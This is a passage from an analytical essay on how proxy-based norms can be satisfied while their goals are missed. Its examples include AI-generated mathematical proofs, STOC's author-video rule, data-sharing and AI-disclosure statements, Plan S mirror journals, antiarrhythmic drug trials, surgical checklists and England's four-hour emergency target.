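| Model produces them; mathematicians need 400 hours to understand each | 2,000 | 25 | 80 |
| Model produces them; mathematicians need 100 hours to understand each | 2,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Model produces them; nobody studies them | 2,000 | 0 | No ratio |

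Every row fully satisfies the norm. In the two middle rows, people understand more proofs than before, but a published proof is much weaker evidence that anyone understands it. Before the model, a reader could be certain that someone did. With the model, the chance that anyone understands a randomly chosen proof is 1 in 80, 1 in 20 or zero, depending on the row.

Even diligent mathematicians could end up in the bottom row, because they may expect little credit for explaining a theorem that a company has already proved. Bessis once announced his favourite theorem, without a proof, on the last slide of a talk, hoping that a younger mathematician would write it up. He now thinks that claiming the result removed anyone's reason to do so.

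A proxy works only while it is hard to produce without achieving the goal. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, recounts a contest in 1535 in which Antonio Fior set Niccolò Tartaglia thirty problems. Tartaglia found a general method for the type of equation involved and solved them all. He could keep the method secret because thirty correct answers were good evidence that he had one. Today a contestant with a phone could give the same answers without knowing anything about equations.

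This differs slightly from Goodhart's law. In the example, the link between proofs and understanding weakens because an easier way to produce proofs has appeared, even if nobody is trying to maximise their number. Incentives then affect how many people use it. A norm can therefore become far less useful without any change to its wording.

Collas (2026) argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that theorems were always a residue of mathematical work, and that the field's economics rested on mistaking them for the product long before AI. That may be a fair criticism of how universities hired people, but the mistake did much less harm while nobody could produce a theorem without doing the work.

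The effort required to get a mathematical result from AI varies widely. Miek Messerschmidt, a mathematician in Johannesburg, told Coda Story that Claude took less than 30 minutes to solve a problem that had stumped him. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge repeatedly guided Claude towards the Riemann proof. Even so, Fukui reports that when Alpöge released the proof, he said he had not yet mastered the large body of mathematics around the argument.

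Alpöge also had little reason to make the proof shorter. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, so he let the Lean version grow. Lean accepts any valid proof, however long. Within five days of the release, a rewrite had reduced the proof to 112,827 lines, which suggests much of the original length was unnecessary.

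That rewrite also partly supports a more hopeful view. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) cites a report that Scott Armstrong and the mathematician Timothy Gowers think people will still come to understand a problem, but some weeks after they have a proof instead of before. This is plausible for one famous proof that hundreds of experts are eager to read, but much less plausible for a large batch. The ten mathematicians in the example would need 80 years to work through 2,000 proofs at 400 hours each, or 20 years at 100 hours. Gowers also worries that people who would have become the next custodians of mathematics will no longer want to do a PhD, which would make the backlog longer.

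*Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) predicts that certified proofs will become abundant while understanding lags behind, though it says people will learn useful methods from some of them. This seems the more likely outcome, at least while companies can produce proofs faster than mathematicians can read them.

### Who decides what counts as compliance

The organisations that a norm binds can also supply the proxy. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination at work but leaves unclear much of what employers should do about it. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, described how personnel managers responded by setting up grievance procedures, formal evaluations and anti-harassment policies. These came to symbolise compliance within organisations, and judges eventually accepted them as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law. Edelman called this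 process *legal endogeneity*, because the organisations that a law regulates help to determine what it means.

*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions about employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly inferred from the presence of these structures that an employer had not discriminated. They were most likely to do so when the employee bringing the case had little power, or when the law required them to rule on something about the organisation that they could not observe. Judges, much like people who write norms, apparently turn to proxies when they cannot observe what they need to assess.

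*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* analyses a representative sample of judicial opinions from the first 35 years after the Act and finds that employers did much better in court when judges relied on such structures without examining them. Some of those employers may have deserved to win, since a grievance procedure that works can prevent discrimination. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019) cautions that translating legal duties into management practices isn't always harmful. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) leaves the question of when symbolic structures are effective to future research.

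Journalists, mathematicians and rival companies judge whether a company has followed AGMAI's recommendations, since no court does. AGMAI never defined "significant support", and OpenAI's pledge of $5 million is now an obvious benchmark. A competitor that offers $6 million will look generous, whether or not either sum pays for much understanding.

Safety frameworks are closer to Edelman's case, because under California's law the regulated company writes much of the test. There is no long record of court decisions yet, so nobody knows whether judges will treat a well-presented framework as evidence that a company is safe.

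### The case for proxies

Despite these problems, a proxy is often better than a direct demand for the goal because it is usually easier to check. Lean and Mathlib's organisations certified the Riemann proof within a day, while Scott Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to distil its ideas, according to Torres. If nobody could rely on a result until people understood it, other mathematicians would have to wait that long to use it.

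Proxies are also clear. A company can find out in advance whether its Lean file compiles, but if AGMAI had told it only to "promote understanding", it could spend millions and still not know whether it had complied. Critics could raise the standard whenever they disliked the company. Sunstein observes in *Problems with Rules* (1995) that rules let people settle cases without closely inspecting the details. This saves work and gives whoever is judging less opportunity to favour friends. Bessis complains about judging mathematicians by theorems, but he credits the system with reducing arbitrariness and nepotism.

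Fukui's experience shows why this matters to an outsider. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, sent a number theory journal a long proof about magic squares, grids of numbers in which every row, column and diagonal has the same sum. The proof claimed that nobody can make a three-by-three magic square from nine different square numbers. A reviewer declined to search for an error, explaining that claimed proofs of this problem almost always contain a hidden one, and suggested formalising the argument in Lean.

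Fukui, a psychiatrist who had never written Lean code, spent months formalising the manuscript with AI coding agents. The reviewer turned out to be right. Lean accepted the earlier steps, but to formalise the last one, Fukui had to state separately a claim that the manuscript had skipped without proving. The proof had to pass the same test as a professional number theorist's would, and in this case trying to meet the proxy also helped Fukui understand the problem.

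## What does academic publishing show?

Journals, research funders and conferences used proxies in their norms long before AGMAI did. They can often see how thousands of people respond to the same few words, and have sometimes rewritten them afterwards.

### Data "available on request"

Researchers who share the data behind a paper let other people check the results and use the data in new ways. Many journals encourage this by asking authors for a *data availability statement*, a sentence or two about where the data are and how to get them. An editor can see at a glance whether a paper has one.

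Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022), in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, tested whether researchers would share their data as promised. They took the 3,556 articles that 333 BioMed Central journals published in January 2019. These journals required a data sharing statement, and 3,416 of the articles had one. The most common kind (42%) offered the data on reasonable request. Gabelica and colleagues then requested the data for 1,792 papers whose authors had said they were willing to share. Only 254 authors replied, and about 120, or 7% of those asked, sent the data.

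Few authors actually refused. More than 1,500 never answered, while nearly half of those who replied sent what they had promised.

The authors included the statement the journals required, but most of them then failed to do what it offered. The journals' norm resembles the duty to publish a safety framework, because an author could satisfy it by writing down a promise and later break that promise without objection from the journal. This comes close to a true case of obeying a norm while defeating its purpose, at least for the authors who promised data and sent none.

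Medical editors ran into the same difficulty. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many medical journals follow, began to require data sharing statements for clinical trials. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* compares 65 surgical trials published before the rule with 65 published after it. None of the earlier trials had a statement, and 11 of the later ones did. Five of those 11 offered data by email. The researchers followed the instructions in each statement, but none of the five replied. They obtained data from two of the earlier trials and two of the later ones, and none of those four trials had a statement.

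Only 11 of the 65 later trials obeyed the rule at all, so this is mainly evidence of breach. Compliance was much better in the leading general journals. *Evaluation of Data Sharing* (Danchev, Min and colleagues, 2021) examined 487 trials in *JAMA*, the *Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found that 68.6% declared they would share data, but only two data sets were publicly available on a journal's website. This is less bad than it looks, because patients' records are sensitive and a trial team may reasonably release them only to people who apply.

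Some authors may promise data merely to get published, a possibility that *Has open data arrived at the British Medical Journal (BMJ)?* set out to investigate. But data can also go unshared for more mundane reasons. When Savage and Vickers (2009) asked ten authors for their data in *Empirical Study of Data Sharing by Authors Publishing in PLoS Journals*, two of the email addresses no longer worked. Four authors refused, and none of them changed their minds when reminded that the journals explicitly required sharing. The journals had already published the papers by then, so they had little leverage.

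A journal has far more influence over authors before it accepts their paper than after. Genetics journals have long used this influence to require authors to deposit DNA sequences in a public database and print the accession number in the paper. The editor can look the number up, and a reader who wants the sequence ten years later can get it without the author's help. If the author only offers to share the data on request, the work is left until later, when the author has nothing to gain from doing it and may have changed jobs.

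Recommending that researchers deposit their data is weaker than requiring it. In March 2014, the publisher PLOS began requiring a data availability statement and named a repository as the preferred place for data. *Data sharing in PLOS ONE* (Federer, Belter and colleagues, 2018) analysed 47,593 papers from roughly the next two years. Papers without a statement became much rarer, but only about 20% of the statements pointed to a repository. A larger share said the data were in the paper or its supplementary files, which may not contain everything another researcher needs.

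In Times Higher Education's *Sharing research data ‘a work in progress’*, Leslie McIntosh, who works on research integrity at the company Digital Science, says that researchers "don't have time to ask for data" and that requiring a data availability statement doesn't make the data any more likely to be there. An author who is required to deposit data can also comply while defeating the purpose, by uploading a spreadsheet whose columns have no labels. But a reviewer can open that file and complain, which isn't possible when the author has only promised to share the data.

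A journal that wants data to be shared should therefore require authors to deposit their data before it accepts a paper, and use the data availability statement to record where the data are. For patients' records, it could accept a repository that screens applicants, so that access no longer depends on an author answering an email.

### Open access and mirror journals

Academic journals traditionally charge libraries for subscriptions. An *open-access* paper is free for anyone to read, and the author or the author's funder often pays the publisher a fee instead. In 2018 a group of research funders called cOAlition S launched Plan S, which would require the researchers they supported to publish open-access papers from 2021. The plan's goal was easy to find in its text, as cOAlition S's *Rationale for the Revisions Made to the Plan S Principles* (2019) begins with the principle that no scholarly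 publication should be locked behind a paywall.

The funders particularly disliked *hybrid* journals, which charge for subscriptions but make an individual article free to read if its author pays a fee. A university may therefore pay the same journal twice, once to publish its own researchers' articles and again to read everyone else's. The obvious rule was to fund publication only in fully open journals.

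Publishers could satisfy that rule with a *mirror journal*. Elsevier launched *Water Research X* as an open-access twin of its subscription journal *Water Research*. In the basic arrangement, the same editors assess papers for both journals by the same standards. An author with a Plan S grant complies by sending a paper to the twin and paying the fee. The original journal still charges libraries, and the publisher has in effect split a hybrid journal into two non-hybrid ones.

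The rule achieved the funders' immediate aim, because everyone could read the funded paper and everything else in a mirror journal for free. But it brought their larger aim, that publishers stop relying on subscriptions, no closer, because a mirror journal gave a publisher a way to keep charging for them.

In its 2019 revision of Plan S, cOAlition S said that funders would not support publication in "hybrid (or mirror/sister) journals" unless the journal was part of a transformative arrangement. Publishers could no longer avoid the rule on hybrid journals by splitting one into a subscription journal and a journal that charges authors. The revision also made the exception for transformative arrangements much more valuable, because a publisher that wanted to keep both its subscriptions and its Plan S authors now had to use it.

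These arrangements came in two main forms. Under a *transformative agreement*, a university or group of universities pays a publisher one sum that covers both reading its journals and publishing open-access articles in them. According to Journal Metrics, a *transformative journal* is a subscription journal whose publisher commits to raising the open-access share each year until the whole journal is open. Both forms allowed subscriptions to continue temporarily, as a transition requires, but the danger was that they would continue indefinitely.

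This could happen without anyone breaking a promise. Suppose 20% of a journal's articles are open access and its publisher raises that share by five percentage points every year. The journal will become fully open in 16 years. Each annual report will show progress, but libraries will still have to subscribe in most of those years.

By the funders' count, about two-thirds of the more than 2,300 journals in the scheme missed their annual targets for 2022, and only about 1% had become fully open. The funders dropped the journals that had fallen behind.

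Here the plan's wording helped, because it had always described the exception as temporary. cOAlition S (2020) allowed funders to pay for hybrid publishing only "within a clearly defined timeframe". Campus Morning Mail's *The EU’s Coalition S will reduce funding channels for journals* reports that the funders kept to this and stopped supporting transformative arrangements at the end of 2024, because continuing would greatly increase the risk "that these arrangements will become permanent". The deadline did not end the subscriptions themselves, because publishers could still sell such agreements to universities.

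The plan had another weakness that no definition could fix, which was that it placed requirements on researchers in the hope of changing how publishers did business. Its principles say that funders will monitor compliance and may sanction the researchers who hold their grants, according to a copy of the cOAlition S guidance. Publishers decide whether a journal charges for subscriptions, but they hold no grants, so the funders' only leverage over them was money that they could partly replace from other sources.

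The case supports giving every exception an end date and yearly targets that show early whether the exception is working. An end date doesn't require drafters to guess what publishers will try next. Naming mirror journals as a forbidden form was also worthwhile, but it came after publishers had thought of them, and publishers can always devise a form that isn't on the list.

### A video of the author

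An author's understanding is harder to check than data or subscriptions because it can't be observed directly. AGMAI expects a mathematician who takes responsibility for a paper to understand it. In 2026 the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, tried to find out whether authors understood their own papers.

STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI tools let people make progress on important open questions without understanding the question or the field, and that such authors would probably be unable to explain their result or say what should come next. The committee worried that it could not properly discuss a flood of papers, that many of them might be mediocre, and that a talk would be of little use if the speaker couldn't answer basic questions. It had reason to worry because submissions had risen by 50% at SODA, an algorithms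 conference, and by 66% at ITCS, another theory conference.

*On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) reports that at least 12 of the 42 papers in one SODA committee member's pile were poor and relied heavily on AI. Half of these were obviously bad. The rest were harder to spot, and one got positive scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages but not the empty proofs further on. Another paper came from people who admitted they had never read it. They had submitted it to see whether a generated paper could get past human referees, and planned to train their system on the referees' comments.

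After what it calls "intense debates" among its 99 members, STOC's committee voted for several new rules for the 2027 conference. An author may appear on at most five submissions. Submissions must name their authors, and the organisers post every submission publicly. Each submission needs a video in which at least one author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose how.

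The limit is meant to control numbers. Names encourage people to stand behind their work, and public posting discourages rushed drafts and lets reviewers use AI without leaking confidential papers. Only the video requirement is aimed directly at understanding.

By November, STOC had listed 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 at each of the two previous conferences. The committee had expected between 1,200 and 1,600, or perhaps many more without the new rules. Nobody knows how many people the rules deterred, but they did not keep submissions near their previous level. The limit of five papers per author is generous in a field where most people used to submit far fewer. Among the first forty numbers on the list, one author appears on five consecutive papers, the maximum allowed. The total may have fallen since, because it predates the 16 November video deadline, and STOC treats a paper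 without a video as withdrawn.

STOC's *Author Video Instructions* say that the video should last 20 to 30 minutes and that the author must be visible. It should cover the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the difficulties the authors overcame. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides and organise the talk, but they must present it themselves, and it "should reflect the authors' own understanding".

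Such a recording shows only that one author can talk about the paper for 20 minutes after unlimited preparation. An author who didn't understand the proof could ask a model for a script, rehearse it and record it again after every stumble. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, thinks reviewers would easily notice a script (*The New STOC Rules for the AI Era*, Computational Complexity, 2026). That's plausible if the author reads aloud in a monotone, but less so if the author is a good lecturer. The paper's other authors don't have to show that they understand any of it.

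Fortnow also points out that making a video takes effort, so someone who can generate a paper with a few prompts must still spend an afternoon explaining it. That may deter some of the people Kretschmer encountered, who had not even opened their own papers. Someone who has to lecture on a proof may also learn it, which would be good even if their motive was to get past the committee. But Fortnow worries that reviewers will mark down authors who aren't native speakers of English because of their accents, which have nothing to do with how well they understand a theorem.

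A more awkward problem is that recordings don't show whether authors can answer questions, which was the committee's worry. STOC could have interviewed authors instead, and ten minutes of unexpected questions would probably have revealed more than half an hour of prepared explanation. Watching each of the 1,665 videos once would take between 555 and about 830 hours, or roughly six to eight hours for each committee member, while a ten-minute live interview about each paper would take 278 hours. Arranging that many calls across time zones would be tedious, but the committee could have interviewed authors only for papers it was about to accept.

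The committee lets reviewers ignore the video altogether, or reject a paper because of a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. Reviewers can therefore judge a video by its purpose and reject a paper whose author fills the 20 minutes with polished generalities. But this works only if a reviewer watches the video. STOC expects reviewers to use the videos mainly when they suspect that AI wrote a paper and that its authors don't understand it, and Kretschmer's experience suggests that the better-disguised papers may not arouse suspicion.

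Huiberts (2026) recalls in *The STOC Video* that the conference began asking authors for recorded talks in 2020 because of the pandemic, and that people who couldn't travel enjoyed them. She spends half a week making each of hers. A good script and good graphics make a video better for those viewers. But now that the video is private and meant to be evidence of understanding, the same polish makes it harder to interpret.

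It is too early to say whether the rule will work. STOC will announce its decisions in February 2027 and hold the conference in June, when the audience can question the speakers. If many speakers can't answer, the committee will at least know. It calls the rules experiments and expects to revise them. It has already revised some details. STOC's *Call for Papers* originally required authors to post their own papers on a public preprint server, but under the later explanation the organisers post them.

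The case supports testing people's understanding by making them use it. Harvard CMSA reports that mathematicians at the October summit took a similar view of responsibility. They held that authors should collectively understand a paper "at a granular level", and that neither formal nor AI-based checking replaces this understanding. A norm based on this principle would require authors to answer questions, with the video as preparation.

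### Rules that authors ignore

Journals also ask authors to disclose their use of AI. Here the main problem is that authors don't follow the requirement as written. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that 70% of 5,114 journals had adopted an AI policy, usually one that required disclosure. They searched the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023, and only 76 (0.1%) contained an explicit disclosure of AI use.

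Some of the others broke no rule, because some journals had no policy, some authors used no AI, and many policies exempt minor language editing. But AI use is now so common that these exceptions can hardly account for nearly all of them. *Almost every biomedical paper now uses AI* (Monnerat, 2026) reports an estimate that 77% of open-access biomedical papers published in 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing or editing. The method cannot distinguish a corrected comma from a discussion section written by a model, so the estimate does not show how many papers broke a rule.

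Mathematicians seem more forthcoming. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) read all 152 new preprints in two areas of mathematics during one week in September. He found that 85 had no statement about AI and 53 reported using it for the mathematics itself. The sample is small, and these authors had not yet faced a journal's rules, but about a third of them volunteered that they had used AI, which almost no authors in He and Bu's sample had disclosed. A missing statement is hard to interpret, because the author may have used no AI or may have used a great deal and preferred not to mention it.

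Confusion is part of the explanation. Oxford University Press's *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (2026) reports a survey of more than 2,600 researchers in which 74% were unclear about what to disclose. Only 36% kept records of their AI use, so many of the others would struggle to describe it accurately even if they wanted to. One respondent tended to "make sure my AI use is undetectable" because of this uncertainty. The publisher has since rewritten its guidelines to specify what authors should report.

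Fear also plays a part, since 44% worried that disclosure would make people think less of their work. They have some grounds for this. A reader who replied to Gasarch (2026), in *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, mostly skips papers whose authors write that they "have verified the proofs and take full responsibility", reasoning that people who didn't bother to write a paper can't expect others to read it.

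Gasarch, a computer scientist, had asked what anyone is supposed to do with disclosures of AI use. If disclosure doesn't affect whether STOC accepts a paper, authors have no reason to lie, but the committee has no obvious reason to ask. If it does, honesty puts authors at a disadvantage. Leung (2026), in *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality*, sensibly suggests treating an AI tool like any other research instrument and describing it in the methods section. A referee who knows that a model wrote the proof of a lemma can read that proof more suspiciously. The journal would have to tell authors that the statement serves this purpose.

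The remedy for breaking a disclosure rule, as for breaking a promise in a safety framework, is enforcement. According to Kretschmer, authors who broke SODA's disclosure rule rarely faced any discipline. The rule was also vague, and even well-meaning authors mostly gave too little detail to be useful. Detection software offers limited help with enforcement because papers a model has merely polished look much like papers it has written, as Andrew Gray of University College London explains in *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象* (王, 2026).

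The simplest improvement is to require a statement about AI use in every paper, even if it reads "no AI was used". De Bie and Fortnow both want this, and the publisher Springer has told De Bie's journal that it will require a statement for all new submissions by the end of 2026. An editor could then return any paper without one, and an author who wanted to hide their use of a model would have to lie instead of not mentioning it.

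Compulsory AI statements could still become as uninformative as many data availability statements, with a line about using a chatbot for "improving readability" appearing in thousands of papers. To avoid this, journals would have to ask specific questions, such as which model the authors used and for which theorem, and occasionally ask to see the records.

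## What does medicine show?

Journals rarely find out whether their norms have improved anyone's understanding. Medical norms usually have a goal that is easier to measure, such as survival. Researchers can compare a proxy with death records, sometimes for millions of patients, to see whether the people who satisfied the proxy also achieved the goal.

### Drugs that corrected the heartbeat

Doctors often judge a treatment by a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement such as blood pressure that stands in for what patients care about, such as living longer. A surrogate may respond to treatment within days, but a trial that measures deaths needs many patients and a lot of time.

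In the 1980s, cardiologists used extra heartbeats as a surrogate for the risk of sudden death after a heart attack. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that a heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system. The extra beats that follow can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping. A drug that suppressed the extra beats should therefore have saved lives. American regulators approved one such drug, flecainide, in 1985 for a different rhythm disorder. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, there was already evidence that the drug could cause irregular rhythms, particularly in people with heart disease.

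The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, tested whether suppressing the extra beats prevented sudden death. The investigators first confirmed that one of the drugs suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo. Everyone who received a drug in the main trial had therefore already responded well by the surrogate measure.

In 1989 the investigators stopped giving patients two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many of the patients taking them were dying. They had assigned 432 patients to encainide and 425 to its placebo, and 323 to flecainide and 318 to its placebo. Journal Watch gives these combined totals after an average of ten months:

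| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The investigators continued testing a third drug, moricizine, in a second trial, which they stopped in 1992, again because of higher mortality.

The investigators could not explain the 37 extra deaths, but irregular heartbeats accounted for 27 of them. The drugs probably suppressed the frequent, mostly harmless extra beats while making a rare, fatal rhythm more likely. This fits causal Goodhart, because a low count of extra beats no longer indicated low risk once a drug had produced it.

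A smaller trial shows how easily researchers can overlook such a result. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* re-examines a study in which 48 patients with suspected heart attacks received the drug lorcainide and 47 received a placebo. After six weeks, nine patients on lorcainide had died, compared with one on the placebo. Among the patients whose heart rhythms the researchers could still record, 2 of 24 on lorcainide had severe irregular rhythms, compared with 13 of 34 on the placebo. The researchers had counted the deaths, but they judged the drug by the heart rhythms of the patients who were still alive. They called it "an effective anti-arrhythmic agent" and noted that they had not designed the study to evaluate survival.

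Doctors may have drawn too broad a lesson from the larger trial. It enrolled only people with a heart attack in the previous two years, but *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended the trial's warning to patients with different heart conditions. If so, the warning became over-inclusive, like Fuller's rule about sleeping in the station.

### Trials that changed their outcomes

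Most trials measure several outcomes, so researchers can report the favorable ones and leave out the others. Suppose a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one outcome. If researchers test it on twelve independent outcomes, it has a 46% chance of appearing to work on at least one.

A trial registry makes this easier to detect. Before the trial starts, the researchers list their outcomes in a dated public entry. In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its member journals would not consider unregistered trials. The policy's stated purpose was to prevent "selective publication and selective reporting of research outcomes". Researchers wanted to publish in those journals, so registration rose sharply, and entries are now almost universally available.

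Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked whether five leading journals reported the outcomes researchers had specified in advance. They examined all 67 trials the journals published over six weeks in late 2015. For each one, they looked for a protocol (a detailed plan) written before the trial began, and used the registry entry if they couldn't find one. They accepted any change of outcome that the paper declared. When a paper had undeclared changes, they sent the journal a letter for publication.

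Fifty-eight of the 67 trials had problems. The papers correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes, the ones a trial is mainly meant to test, and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes each without declaring them.

| Journal | Trials | Letters needed | Letters published | Primary outcomes correctly reported |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 | 44% |
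| *British Medical Journal* | 3 | 2 | 2 | 25% |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 | 82% |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 | 71% |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 | 96% |

All five journals were publicly listed as endorsing CONSORT, a set of guidelines under which authors should report every outcome they specified and explain any changes. But the *New England Journal* replied, "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT". It also said it lacked space for every outcome, which is hard to reconcile with the undeclared outcomes added in its papers. It suggested that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, which took Goldacre's team one to seven hours per trial.

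*JAMA* said that inaccurate registry entries were "more of an issue for the individuals overseeing the trial registries". *The Lancet* published most of the letters, after an average delay of 150 days, but its editors never said whether they thought the papers were wrong. The *British Medical Journal* posted the letters it received online and formally corrected one trial.

The editors of *Annals* made a better argument. They wrote that researchers sometimes choose poor outcomes at the start, and that specifying outcomes in advance is "not an altar at which to worship". That would be a good reason to let researchers change an outcome, but not to let them conceal the change. *Annals* also preferred protocols to registry entries, although none of its five trials had a public protocol from before the trial. One paper offered its protocol on request, but when Goldacre and colleagues asked for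 it, the drug company replied that it was confidential. The offer had satisfied the journal without giving readers access, a problem shared by many data availability statements.

The *New England Journal* was among the least receptive to criticism but had the best record on primary outcomes, so an editor's attitude to critical letters is a poor guide to how well the journal's papers report outcomes. The percentages for *Annals* and the *British Medical Journal* rest on only a few trials. The study covers only published papers, so it cannot show whether registration made it harder to hide an entire trial.

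Selective reporting in registered trials comes close to a true case of obeying a norm while defeating its purpose. The researchers registered their trials, but many then reported different outcomes, which registration was meant to prevent. Registration did make the switching visible, however. Only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol from before they began, so for the rest the registry was usually the only way to check. The editors could have checked before publication and asked the researchers to explain any differences, which would have taken less time than it took an outside team.

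### The surgical checklist

In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) drew up a checklist of 19 items for surgical teams to confirm aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items concern physical tasks, such as giving antibiotics and counting sponges. Others are meant to make team members talk to each other. Everyone gives their name and role, and the surgeon describes the critical steps and how much blood the patient may lose.

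Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, introduced the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. None of the hospitals had previously held formal team briefings. The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the change and 3,955 after it. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

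Hospitals around the world quickly adopted the checklist. From July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared surgical outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before they introduced a checklist (109,341 procedures) and the three months after (106,370 procedures). After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

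Ontario's surgical teams may have ticked the boxes without having the conversations. Almost every large community hospital reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations, although those figures date from 2013, about three years after most hospitals adopted it. The hospitals typically had a nurse record whether the team had completed the list. In the eight-hospital study, researchers trained the staff and visited each site, yet teams carried out all six measured steps for only 56.7% of patients, which makes it hard to believe that Ontario's teams were nearly perfect.

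But neither study measured the conversations. Haynes and colleagues say they could not measure how often teams held the briefings, so even their success doesn't show that talking saved lives. Completing every item on the checklist may not matter much either. In *Degree of Observance of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a study of 11,151 operations, deaths fell significantly even though teams fully completed only 39% of the checklists.

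Other differences could explain much of the gap between the two results. Ontario's patients were at lower risk, because a fifth of procedures were on the eye and 61% were day cases. In the eight hospitals, fewer than 10% of patients were day cases. Ontario's death rate before the checklist was already lower than the eight hospitals' rate after it. In the four hospitals in rich countries, deaths fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, a drop that could have been due to chance.

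The earlier study may also have overestimated the benefit. It had no comparison group, and the researchers told each hospital about its weaknesses before introducing the checklist, so staff may have improved for other reasons. Urbach and colleagues note that the only studies to find similarly large benefits included team training or a broader safety programme. However, 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals also used a special intervention or educational programme, so training can explain the different results only if its quality differed.

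The Ontario result is compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so it doesn't prove that the checklist was useless. If the small observed difference was real, about 64 fewer people died over the three months. But the result rules out anything like the halving of deaths seen in the first study. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, also found mixed results.

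Lower-risk patients and an overestimate in the first study probably explain more of the difference than empty ticking does. Hospitals' compliance figures can't settle the question, because Ontario's records would show 100% whether nurses ticked items that nobody had read aloud or teams recited every item without listening to each other. The first would be a plain breach that the hospitals misreported, while the second would follow the checklist's wording but miss its purpose.

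### The four-hour target

Since 2004, emergency departments in England have had a target for the share of patients they admit, discharge or transfer within four hours of arrival. The target was 98% at first, and the government lowered it to 95% in 2010. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each patient who stayed longer than four hours, more than twice the average payment for treating a patient. Managers who kept missing the target could lose their jobs. A medical student complained that "patients are referred to by their time", because a patient's name on the electronic board lit up in red after three hours.

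The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* (2020) reports that more than 10% of patients left the emergency department in the last ten minutes before the four-hour limit. This looks like evidence of gaming. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied 24.7 million visits to 184 departments between April 2011 and March 2013. They first checked whether staff had falsified the times. Invented times tend to favour certain final digits, and the digits in these records suggested that staff had miscoded fewer than 1% of them.

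To meet the target, doctors ordered more tests and admitted 12% more of the affected patients than they otherwise would have. Gruber and colleagues call these extra admissions "placeholders" because they led to no significant increase in procedures or days in hospital. A patient who moved to a ward at three hours and fifty-five minutes met the target, even if they received little care there. The extra admissions helped to raise the cost of care by about 5%.

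The researchers had no usable records from before 2004 and no English hospitals without the target for comparison. They therefore used the shape of the data to estimate what would have happened without the target.

1. They counted the patients who left at each waiting time and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the period from 180 to 400 minutes, where the target could have changed when people left.
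2. The gap between this curve and the real departures showed how many patients had left early because of the target. Patients in the affected period left 21 minutes sooner on average, and those who moved from after the limit to before it left 59 minutes sooner.
3. They fitted a similar curve to the death rate at each waiting time, leaving out the period around the limit. From the two curves, they calculated the death rate to expect just before four hours, once the patients who would otherwise have stayed longer had joined that group.
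4. The actual death rate was lower than this, by 0.4 percentage points within 30 days of the visit. That is a 14% reduction.

The effect shrank to about 3% of deaths after a year because some patients who survived the first month died later. The institute estimates that this still meant about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13.

This method assumes that doctors did not choose healthier patients to hurry through. Gruber and colleagues found no significant difference in age or in how many had come by ambulance. The hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the true benefit larger than the estimate. Doctors also had little opportunity to choose, because a department typically had only three or four patients approaching the limit at once. The estimate covers the effect of the deadline in departments that had already reorganised to meet it, not that of the whole policy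 since 2004.

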